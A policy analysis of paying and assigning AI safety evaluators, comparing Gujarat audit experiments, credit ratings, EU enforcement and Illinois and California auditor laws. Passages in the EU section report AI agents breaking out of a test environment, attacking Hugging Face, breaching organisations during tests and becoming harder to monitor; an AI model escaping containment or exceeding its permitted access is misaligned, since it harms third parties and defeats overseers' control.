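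The accuracy bonus began a year after the other parts of the reform, which gives a partial indication of its separate effect. At the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at reform plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The bonus's introduction was not randomized separately, so anything else that changed for reform plants then could explain the rise. Backchecks may also have had their own effect, since outside the reform, auditors reported more accurately after the colleges had checked one of their plants.

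The experiment also lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the backcheckers might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors, as the auditors had with the plants.

### Choosing whom to inspect

Random choice worked well for matching auditors to plants, but in a second, overlapping Gujarat experiment, the same four economists found that it worked badly for deciding which plants government inspectors should visit. According to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that runs field experiments, 481 of 960 heavily polluting plants received enough inspections to meet the official minimum. Each had a visit in the first quarter of the year and a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter. The other 479 plants formed the comparison group. The Board's staff made the extra visits but could not choose where to go.

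*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that inspections more than doubled but compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the Board chose itself. When it chose, the Board inspected half the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a model of the Board's behaviour, the researchers estimated that inspections the Board chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That ratio comes from a simulation fitted to the experiment, so its direction is more certain than its size.

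The two experiments are compatible because they randomised different things. One showed that plants abused the power to choose their auditor, and the other that the regulator was fairly good at choosing which plants to inspect. An AI agency could therefore keep developers out of the choice of evaluator and use its own judgement about which flagged models need deep testing. Duflo and colleagues found that the Board had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would have reduced emissions. Training compute is a similarly poor signal of danger, which strengthens the case for a second filter of cheap tests. The agency should still pick a few models at random, because otherwise it could not tell how many dangerous models it had missed. The PCAOB cannot estimate an error rate for audits in general for the same reason, since it chooses files by risk.

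### Credit ratings and the board that never met

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay, and since the 1970s bond issuers have usually paid for the ratings on their own bonds. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that packaged mortgages into bonds could show the package to several rating agencies and hire the one that offered the best grade. An agency that was too strict lost the fee, and most of the business came from a few large banks. Many of the mortgage bonds with top grades later collapsed.

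Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of credit-rating agencies that support the suspicion of bias. Griffin and Tang studied one agency and found that the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex debt more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. The gap between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

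In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement for rating agencies to be paid upfront. An agency then stood to lose less on any one deal by being strict, but the issuer still chose which agency to approach next time. In May 2010 the Senate went further, voting 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican. It would have created a board under the SEC to choose which agency gave each new mortgage bond or similar product its first rating. Negotiators from the two chambers took the board out of the final Dodd-Frank Act and told the SEC to study the idea. The SEC's staff reported in 2012 without endorsing it, and the commission held a public discussion the next year but never created the board.

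Opponents argued that agencies with guaranteed work might stop competing on quality, and that investors might treat an assigned rating as a government endorsement and check less themselves. The board would also have had to decide which agencies were competent, although it may take years to find out that a rating was bad. The largest agencies also had the most business to lose.

For AI, the most serious of these objections seems to be the fear of an apparent government endorsement. If a state-assigned evaluator cleared a model that later helped someone mount an attack, many people would blame the state. The worry about quality is weaker, because the Gujarat researchers measured auditors' accuracy and paid them for it, an incentive the rating proposal lacked. Ratings also take unusually long to fail, while outsiders often break a released model's safeguards within days, so a careless verdict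 on safeguards could embarrass an evaluator quickly.

### Soft pressure on AI evaluators

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists fears that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of bond ratings, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, told a California Senate hearing in autumn 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that they can keep working together, CalMatters reported. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic state assembly member who backed California's new laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that some evaluators feel they must be careful because they hope the companies will "let us back in."

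Saurous's remark is the better evidence, since he was describing his own profession in public and had little to gain from saying it, while Bauer-Kahan was passing on what unnamed evaluators had told her. Neither gave an example of a finding that an evaluator had softened or left out. In Gujarat, too, everyone involved already believed that the audits were unreliable, but only the backchecks showed how unreliable they were. Nobody has yet run a comparable check on AI evaluators.

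Both remarks are about access at least as much as money. A plant in Gujarat could not bar its auditor, because the law required an audit and the researchers had assigned the firm. AI developers mostly take part voluntarily, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers negotiate the scope, the access and often the right to publish in confidential contracts. An evaluator funded entirely by donations still needs the developer to give it access. There are also very few leading developers, so losing one would hurt an evaluator much more than losing one textile plant would have hurt an auditor in Surat. Changing who pays would therefore leave much of the pressure in place unless the law also gave evaluators a right of access.

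### Who else could pay

In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no market where someone other than the audited party hired the auditor, so there is little experience with other arrangements. Each alternative removes one source of bias but adds a new difficulty.

Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to put money into a common pool that pays evaluators, an idea that Jefferson Public Radio reports Anthropic has also endorsed. Evaluators would then not bill the companies they evaluate. But companies that contribute voluntarily can stop, and with so few large developers, a single withdrawal could leave the pool short of money. If developers sit on the board that spends the money, or can still name their preferred evaluator, evaluators will have as much incentive to be lenient as if developers paid them directly.

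Under a compulsory levy, developers can't withdraw their funding or free-ride on others' contributions. Listed American companies already fund the PCAOB this way, and Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for a large expansion of AI auditing. A levy would require a law and a rule for dividing the bill. A charge per flagged model would give developers a reason to stay just under the compute threshold, while a charge on revenue would fall on products that carry little risk.

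A panel of experts advising California's governor has proposed a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, according to CalMatters. The money would go to CalCompute, a public computing project. The surcharge would add more to the price of a thorough audit than to that of a superficial one, giving companies another reason to choose the cheaper auditor.

If the state assigns evaluators, as the same panel asked California to consider, developers can't shop for lenient ones, and evaluators no longer need to please a developer to win the next job. But the official who assigns the work gains power over both sides and could send a lenient evaluator to a favoured company. Gujarat avoided this by assigning auditors at random, which was possible because any accredited auditor could take the same readings. AI evaluators specialise. Apollo Research, for example, concentrates on whether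 models deceive people, and SecureBio on biological risks. A draw limited to one specialty might include only two firms, which would leave little to chance, while a draw across all evaluators could send a specialist in deception to test a model's knowledge of viruses.

Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor must first learn a client's books. The same reasoning applies to an evaluator who has to learn a developer's systems. Longer assignments would avoid repeating that work, but would also give the evaluator and the developer time to grow comfortable with each other.

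A price fixed in advance stops developers from making payment depend on the result and stops evaluators from underbidding each other until nobody can afford to do the tests. It works best where every job costs about the same. The British institute moves a model to more demanding tests when early results look worrying, and an evaluator who did this for a single flat fee would lose money. A set price for each stage would be better, provided that someone other than the evaluator approved the move to the next stage, because evaluators would otherwise have a reason to find every model worrying.

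Insurers are the most natural private payers, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues say that models in which insurers or regulators pay deserve particular attention. But an insurer cares only about losses it might have to cover. California law counts an AI incident as catastrophic if it kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in theft or property damage, and an insurer would probably cap its cover well below the cost of the worst cases. It may also exclude AI risks altogether. A developer could then go without cover, or still shop for a lenient evaluator by choosing the insurer that uses the least demanding one.

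Business customers could also pay, and they have a direct interest in whether a model works safely. But each would rather read a report another customer had bought, and few would pay to learn about dangers to non-customers.

For models that could harm many outsiders, the most promising combination seems to be a compulsory levy, random assignment among evaluators qualified in the relevant field, and published prices for each stage of testing. This is the closest match to what worked in Gujarat. Its main weakness is the supply of evaluators, since random assignment needs several qualified ones in each field. Compulsion also has a drawback that payment reform cannot remove. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a legal requirement.

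### Can anyone backcheck an AI evaluation?

The Gujarat reform depended on someone else being able to repeat the auditor's measurement. The colleges used the auditors' equipment and procedures, and they arrived before a plant was likely to have changed much. Brundage and colleagues describe AI evaluations that would be very hard to repeat. Evaluators rely on private prompts and on individual experts whose methods nobody has fully written down. Developers sometimes update a model during the test or quietly substitute a cheaper version when their servers are busy, and even the timing of requests can change a result.

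Some of these obstacles are practical. A saved copy of the tested model would let the backchecker test the same version after an update, and the evaluator could give the backchecker its prompts, settings and complete logs under a duty of secrecy. Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work, which would help where the methods are safe to reveal.

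Honest evaluators' results would still differ by chance, but a regulator can allow for this. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 30% of attempts. Two such evaluators who each made 50 independent attempts could report success rates up to 18 percentage points apart. With 500 attempts each, the gap would seldom exceed six points. Emissions from the Gujarat plants also varied from day to day, so the researchers averaged over several pollutants and looked for auditors whose figures were consistently too low, rather than expecting any single reading to match. An AI regulator could similarly compare an evaluator's results with backchecks across many tasks and several models, although it would have far fewer models than Gujarat had plants.

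This approach suits automated tests that produce a score much better than attacks on a model's safeguards, where the outcome depends on the attacker's skill and persistence. If a backchecker gets past a safeguard that the first evaluator called sound, the first report was wrong, but the evaluator may have worked carefully and missed an unusual trick. If the backchecker also fails, the safeguard may be strong or both may have missed the same weakness. A regulator could reasonably penalise an evaluator for reporting attacks that its logs show it never tried, or for missing weaknesses that most others find, but not for a single miss.

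The backchecker also needs income that does not depend on the developers or the evaluators it checks. Gujarat used colleges that could not compete for the same audits. Government institutes could backcheck AI evaluations, since they do not sell them, but they too would need the developer's consent.

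## The European Commission: appointed experts for AI models, private auditors for large platforms

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to test an AI model without its developer's agreement, which the British and American institutes still need. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and access, test a model with its own staff or with experts it appoints, and seek fines. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, the largest platforms instead hire and pay a private auditor every year. The Commission enforces the AI rules as well as the DSA, so it has to work with both kinds of review.

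### From the compute threshold to a fine

A developer whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks. In the notification, it can contest the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model is still classified as posing systemic risk.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission considers criteria such as parameter count, dataset size and number of registered users. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest. This lets the EU cover a capable model trained with little compute, such as DeepSeek-R1, but someone first has to notice the model and argue that it should be designated.

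Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The AI Office checks compliance, normally starting with a request for information. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before demanding access.

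*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out what that access can include. The Commission can ask for the source code, the model's parameters and the systems that host it, with as much access as the developer's own employees have, or more. It can set minimum speeds so that a developer cannot obstruct a test with a slow connection. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the testers do.

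The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, by public procurement or directly from its scientific panel. When it assesses their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A ban would exclude many of the most experienced people, since private evaluators have mostly learned their trade by working with developers. The Commission chooses the expert, though the developer can object.

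If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has preliminary grounds to find an infringement. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer its preliminary findings, at least 21 days to reply and access to the file. Anthropic had none of these protections when the US Commerce Department restricted its models by letter in June.

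### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably the better one, because his firm represents developers before the Office. One set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

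The AI Office then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about particular incidents. In July OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models breached three organisations during tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the Office had sent both companies further questions on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The questions covered the number of incidents, their effects in Europe and the companies' changes to their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to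 Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

Both companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expect formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, so by early December the Commission had not publicly moved past the first stage. On 11 September, a spokesperson had already mentioned recalling models (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), but the Commission has not announced an evaluation under Article 92 or a fine.

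The law is unclear about tests inside a company, which is one reason for caution. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and the Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation. But developers of models with systemic risk must assess the risks that arise from development, and Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could count as a failure to do so. If the exemption applied, the Commission would have strong powers over a model after its release but weak ones before it, when the model might be running with its safeguards off.

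### A panel that can raise the alarm

Much of the AI Office's outside expertise comes from its scientific panel. The Commission appointed 60 members on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. They advise on classifying models, help develop evaluation methods and may carry out evaluations under Article 92. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) lists frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing among their fields.

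The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert. By simple majority, members can warn the AI Office that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that an unclassified model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert lets the Commission request documents, evaluate the model or designate it as posing systemic risk. A third of the members, with one acting as rapporteur, can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, but the AI Office may refuse.

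Accredited evaluators can work for many developers, but the Commission selects panel members as individuals, and they have no clients in that role. Panel members cannot work for a developer or hold a contract with one during their term, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*, and they publish their interests. The Commission pays them for particular tasks. The panel's alert starts an inquiry, whereas a developer could show an accredited evaluator's report to customers as evidence of safety.

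This removes the financial tie that distorted the audits in Gujarat, but it narrows the pool. At least 80% of members must come from the EU or its partners in the European Free Trade Association and European Economic Area, so no more than 12 of the 60 can come from Britain, the United States and everywhere else, where most of the leading developers and many evaluators are based. No more than three may come from any one country. Even so, five of the 60, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, are current or former members of one research centre at the University of Cambridge, according to the university. The field is small, and part-time advisers cannot replace a permanent testing team.

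### Staff and outside help

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most of the unit's staff have a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan counted 36 people in the unit in July (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The AI Security Institute has more than twice as many technical staff and has no enforcement duties.

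The AI Office has had difficulty hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025) reported that at least two employees had left for the British institute in 2025. It put the Office's funding at €46.5 million, less than half the £100 million the British institute started with. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had argued that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported that the Office planned to add 53 staff, but partly to take over other enforcement work and run a scheme for supervised trials of AI systems.

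In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, with separate contracts for subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, Mätzler reports. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building secure environments in which to examine models itself.

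Computing could cost more than expertise. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) notes that the rules on the scientific panel do not specify who pays for it. The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of OpenAI's services, which OpenAI supplied free. The Commission can order a developer to provide access, which could be read broadly to include the computing needed to use it. If the developer disputes that reading, the evaluation may be delayed until the legal question is resolved.

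### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

Because the AI Office can examine only a few models, developers do most of the testing. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, describes how they can meet their duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks before release, in addition to its own tests. The Code allows two exceptions:

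- The developer can show that the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through a full assessment. The new model must not score materially higher on relevant tests or create new ways of causing harm.
- The developer has looked for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

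The first exception leaves the comparison to the developer, whose judgement an external test is supposed to check. The second is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a developer little reason to make the job attractive. A call for evaluators with a low fee or a tight deadline could genuinely fail to attract any.

Evaluators must receive "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the Code does not specify what this means. It accepts current best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. They propose to read these as three levels:

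| Level | Access to the model | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Black-box, with minimal information | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, "the state of the art" | Grey-box, with substantial information | Significant jumps in ability |
| AL3, "more innovative" | White-box, with comprehensive information | Step-changes in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

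The levels are their interpretation and do not bind the AI Office. Charnock and colleagues also found that evaluators often get only days to test a model when they need weeks. The AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, for example, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Code is stricter on one point after release, when signatories must give selected evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to a version with the fewest safeguards.

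The Code lets developers choose their own evaluators, who need no accreditation. The AI Act requires evaluation, including adversarial testing, but mentions external testing only as one option in a recital, the explanatory part of the text. Virkkunen seems to have overstated the law when she told journalists that the Act obliges developers to use external experts. Developers that signed the Code have promised more, but one that refused to sign could argue that thorough internal testing is enough.

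In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to verify claims about test results and training compute, which would also help show whether developers notify their models honestly. Martino Lena (2026) similarly argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that access alone would leave the Office dependent on each company's idea of what "safe" means and when to stop testing. She proposes a public list of the choices that developers must disclose, without prescribing what those choices should be. The list would cost little and give external evaluators something definite to check.

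### An auditor every year for large platforms

Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can designate an online platform or search engine as very large once it averages 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. User numbers are a better proxy for harm than training compute because they measure how many people a failure could reach, but they don't show how well a company manages its risks.

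A designated company must assess the systemic risks of its service every year, for example to elections, children and fundamental rights. It must also commission and pay for an independent audit of its compliance with the Act. The company chooses the auditor and must give it access to data and premises. The auditor cannot charge a fee that depends on the result, and cannot have sold the company related consulting in the previous 12 months. It can serve the same company for at most ten consecutive years, though Gujarat's shorter limit of three years did not keep auditors honest.

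The auditor rates compliance with each obligation as positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The company has a month to explain what it will change, or why it rejects a recommendation, and must publish the audit report within a few months.

The first round of reports appeared in late November 2024. Large accounting firms did most of the audits, with EY auditing Meta's and Google's services and KPMG auditing TikTok. The consultancy FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, a small specialist firm, audited Wikipedia. Several reports ended in a negative overall opinion, so these auditors were at least willing to record failures, unlike the private firms that recommended clearance for every medical device they sent to the FDA. But a negative opinion under these rules may reflect anything from one missing field in an advertising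 database to a serious failure to protect children, so the overall opinions are poor evidence of how safe the platforms are.

The audits are weakest on the most important duty, risk assessment. Auditors can check whether an advertising database is complete because the law lists what it must contain. But no law or standard defines an adequate assessment of risks to elections, so auditors chose their own benchmarks, partly drawing on ones the platforms supplied. A platform could meet those benchmarks with a well-documented process and still reach the wrong conclusion about the risks.

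The other concern is auditors' independence. Before the EU adopted the law, the Oxford researchers Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned that a handful of rich platforms could capture the few firms able to audit them. There is now some evidence for this concern. EY also audits the financial accounts of Meta and of Google's parent, Alphabet, which the DSA's ban on related consulting does not prevent. No body accredits DSA auditors or regularly inspects their files, as the PCAOB does for accountants. The platform itself must confirm that its auditor meets the legal conditions.

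An auditor's opinion does not bind the Commission, which has built its main cases without waiting for one. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and issued preliminary findings the following July, four months before the first audits appeared. In October 2025 it reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had restricted researchers' access to data. That December it fined X €120 million over its misleading blue checkmarks, its advertising database and its obstruction of researchers' access. In January 2026 it opened another investigation of X, over sexually explicit images linked to its AI tool Grok, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) recounts. The private reports may help staff choose where to look, but the fine against X rested on the Commission's own two-year investigation.

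Platforms also pay the Commission an annual fee that covers the cost of supervising them. The law caps the fee at 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income, and the first round was to raise about €45 million. Because the cap depends on profit, a company that makes a loss pays nothing, and its competitors pay more. Meta and TikTok challenged the calculation. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set their fees because the Commission had adopted the method in the wrong legal form. The court left the fees in place for up to a year while the Commission corrected the error.

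### What each design asks of the Commission

| | AI Act, general-purpose models | Digital Services Act, large platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Routine review | The developer, plus evaluators it chooses if it signed the Code | A yearly audit by a private firm the platform chooses |
| Review for the Commission | Its own staff or experts it appoints | Its own staff, with outside experts if needed |
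| Accreditation | None | None |
| Funding of Commission staff | EU budget | Mostly the supervisory fee |

The AI Act puts more work on the Commission's staff. They must decide which models to examine, find competent and independent experts, specify the access they need, interpret the results and defend any order in court. Appointed experts can do some of the testing, but the staff must still make all of those decisions. If the AI Office never evaluates a model, it may receive no evaluation independent of its developer, especially if the developer has not signed the Code. The Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, so the Office probably influences developers mainly through the possibility that it will test any given model.

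The DSA requires every large platform to undergo a private audit each year, and the Commission reads the reports and investigates what looks wrong. This saves the Commission money only if it can rely on the reports. Checking their reliability would mean repeating some of the audits, which requires the technical staff that private auditing was supposed to make unnecessary. Inspecting the auditors' files would be a less expensive first step, and the Commission can already demand information from the auditors.

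Both laws now apply to OpenAI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine. OpenAI must therefore commission a yearly audit of that service, while the AI Office supervises the models behind it. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, argues that neither law can replace the other, because the DSA does not regulate how companies train models. She wants the two enforcement teams to share their risk assessments.

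If the AI Office were to charge developers for supervision, as the FDA charges device makers, it should base the fee on turnover, like the AI Act's fines. The DSA's formula caps the fee by profit, so it might collect nothing from an AI company that spends billions on training and reports a loss.

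## Illinois and California: an audit duty and an accreditation scheme

Illinois and California both passed laws on private AI auditing in 2026. Illinois requires the largest developers to hire an auditor every year but does not accredit auditors. California will register auditors and recognise the more expert ones, but does not require developers of advanced models to hire them. In November the California government proposed combining the two approaches, with compulsory reviews by licensed organisations.

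### The yearly audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, usually called SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The state Senate had passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House 110 to 0 on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

The Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It requires audits only of "large frontier developers", which build such models and, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. California's law on advanced AI uses the same two figures, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden. The revenue test spares small companies the cost of an audit. But a well-funded start-up could afford to train a model with more than 10^26 operations before it had much revenue, and that model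 could be as dangerous as a larger rival's.

Each large developer must hire an independent auditor from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses its internal compliance controls. Most of the Act's duties concern documents and procedures. A developer must publish a framework describing how it recognises dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft, and makes sure its staff follow the framework. It must also publish a risk summary before releasing a new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

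The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The auditor doesn't have to test a model to do this. If a developer's framework commits it to testing hacking ability before each release, the auditor can check that the developer ran the test and acted on the result, but doesn't have to repeat it. The Act specifies which subjects the framework must cover but lets the developer set the danger levels, so a company that set them too high could pass the audit every year.

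Even so, the audit could catch things outside testers would miss, such as a release that went ahead after a failed test or an incident the company never reported. An auditor with access to the logs at OpenAI or Anthropic might have found some of this year's incidents before the press reported them.

An Illinois auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. It may have no financial tie to the developer other than the audit fee, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and no public body approves the auditor in advance. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Act, so a dispute about an auditor's competence would probably begin after the audit, if at all. The ban on result-based fees doesn't stop the developer from hiring a different auditor the next year.

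The Act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. The accounting profession's standards would help an auditor sample release records, but they contain no criteria for a good test of a model's safeguards.

State officials may see less than the auditor found. According to Levi and colleagues, the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report with a summary within 30 days of receiving it, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Officials may be able to obtain more, because the official summary on LegiScan mentions rules on access to audit results and a new exemption from the state's freedom of information law. The developer must also keep the report for the life of the model plus five years.

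A developer that fails to commission an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The maximum first penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue floor, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 3% of annual revenue. The penalty may exceed the price of an audit, but the publication of a bad report is probably a more serious threat to a large developer.

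Illinois can also charge large developers for the cost of running the Act. Like the PCAOB's levy, this charge pays for the public body's work, not for the auditors.

### California's register of auditors

Governor Newsom signed SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, on 9 September 2026. SB 813 expressly does not require an audit before developing or deploying an AI system in California. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and an earlier draft would also have required independent audits from 2030. The legislature dropped the audit requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

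California does require audits for a narrower danger, harm to children. SB 1119, which Newsom signed the day after the two auditor laws, requires independent audits of companies that run companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. These audits may well be some of the first compulsory work for auditors on the state's register.

AB 1405 creates that register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI company needs in order to comply with state law. A model tester such as METR would seem to fall outside this definition unless its tests formed part of a compliance audit.

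Registration is a licence, because working without it will be illegal, but it is easy to get. According to Mondaq (2026), an applicant must supply a business name and contact details, the laws it audits against, any certificates it holds, a description of its services, and a written procedure that refers to published standards. The list includes no examination or minimum experience. Gujarat had stricter accreditation for its pollution auditors, and it did not keep them honest.

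The independence rules are more specific. An auditor may not:

- take on an audit if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity
- evaluate its own earlier work
- assign someone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the same company in the past 12 months
- seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit

The last rule was stricter in an earlier version of the bill, which barred an auditor from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit, according to the official summaries on CalMatters' bill-tracking page, *AB 1405* (2026). Under the final law, an auditor could finish the work one week and open talks about a job the next. In 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had proposed amendments to restrict such moves further, but the legislature loosened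 the rule instead. An auditor who hopes for a job with the company can soften a report as easily as one who hopes for future fees, though a long ban would discourage specialists from becoming auditors while there are so few of them, which is a fair argument for a short one.

The state treats licensed accountants in good standing with the California Board of Accountancy as meeting some of the independence and reporting rules, and the Board investigates complaints against them. This partial exemption avoids putting one firm under two sets of ethics rules. It could also cover a large part of the market, since big accounting firms did most of the first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. Accountants' ethics rules help with independence, but an accounting licence isn't evidence that its holder understands AI models.

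Each audit report must set out the scope, the results, the limitations, the remedies for any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. The report goes to the company, and the auditor must keep it and the supporting papers for at least ten years. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct through the register, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from it and refer the case to the attorney general. But the official summary describes no routine inspections of audit files like those the PCAOB carries out, and an AI developer would have no reason to complain about a generous report.

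### The voluntary tier

SB 813 sets up a second, optional level of recognition. An auditor can apply to become an independent verification organisation (IVO), a title the state gives to those that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing methods to assess them. The applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it plans to use. The agency will consider whether the applicant has staff with enough technical skill, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses.

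The law explicitly allows an IVO to take payment from the company it assesses, at "reasonable market rates", as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. An IVO must report every year on its methods and on any change in its funding sources that bears on its independence. The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and these must take account of conflicts of interest, misleading reports, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is important because an IVO could hold information that would help someone steal or misuse a model.

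The agency must also convene working groups to help identify the standards, and these must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Companies know the most about how their models work, and rivals may catch each other's self-serving suggestions. But companies have similar interests on some questions, such as how much access an auditor should have.

Another provision calls for the agency to avoid duplicate work by accepting existing audits that meet substantially similar requirements. Mondaq gives as examples audits under NIST's risk management framework and under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. These frameworks mostly concern how a company organises its work, so audits under them could replace some of a compliance review but very little of a test for dangerous capabilities.

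SB 813 gives a developer one modest reason to volunteer. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. According to Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but a court might treat the audit as a point in the developer's favour. The audit could also hurt the developer if it listed a weakness that the company never fixed, because the person suing would want the jury to read it. California courts may soon face such questions, because the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents.

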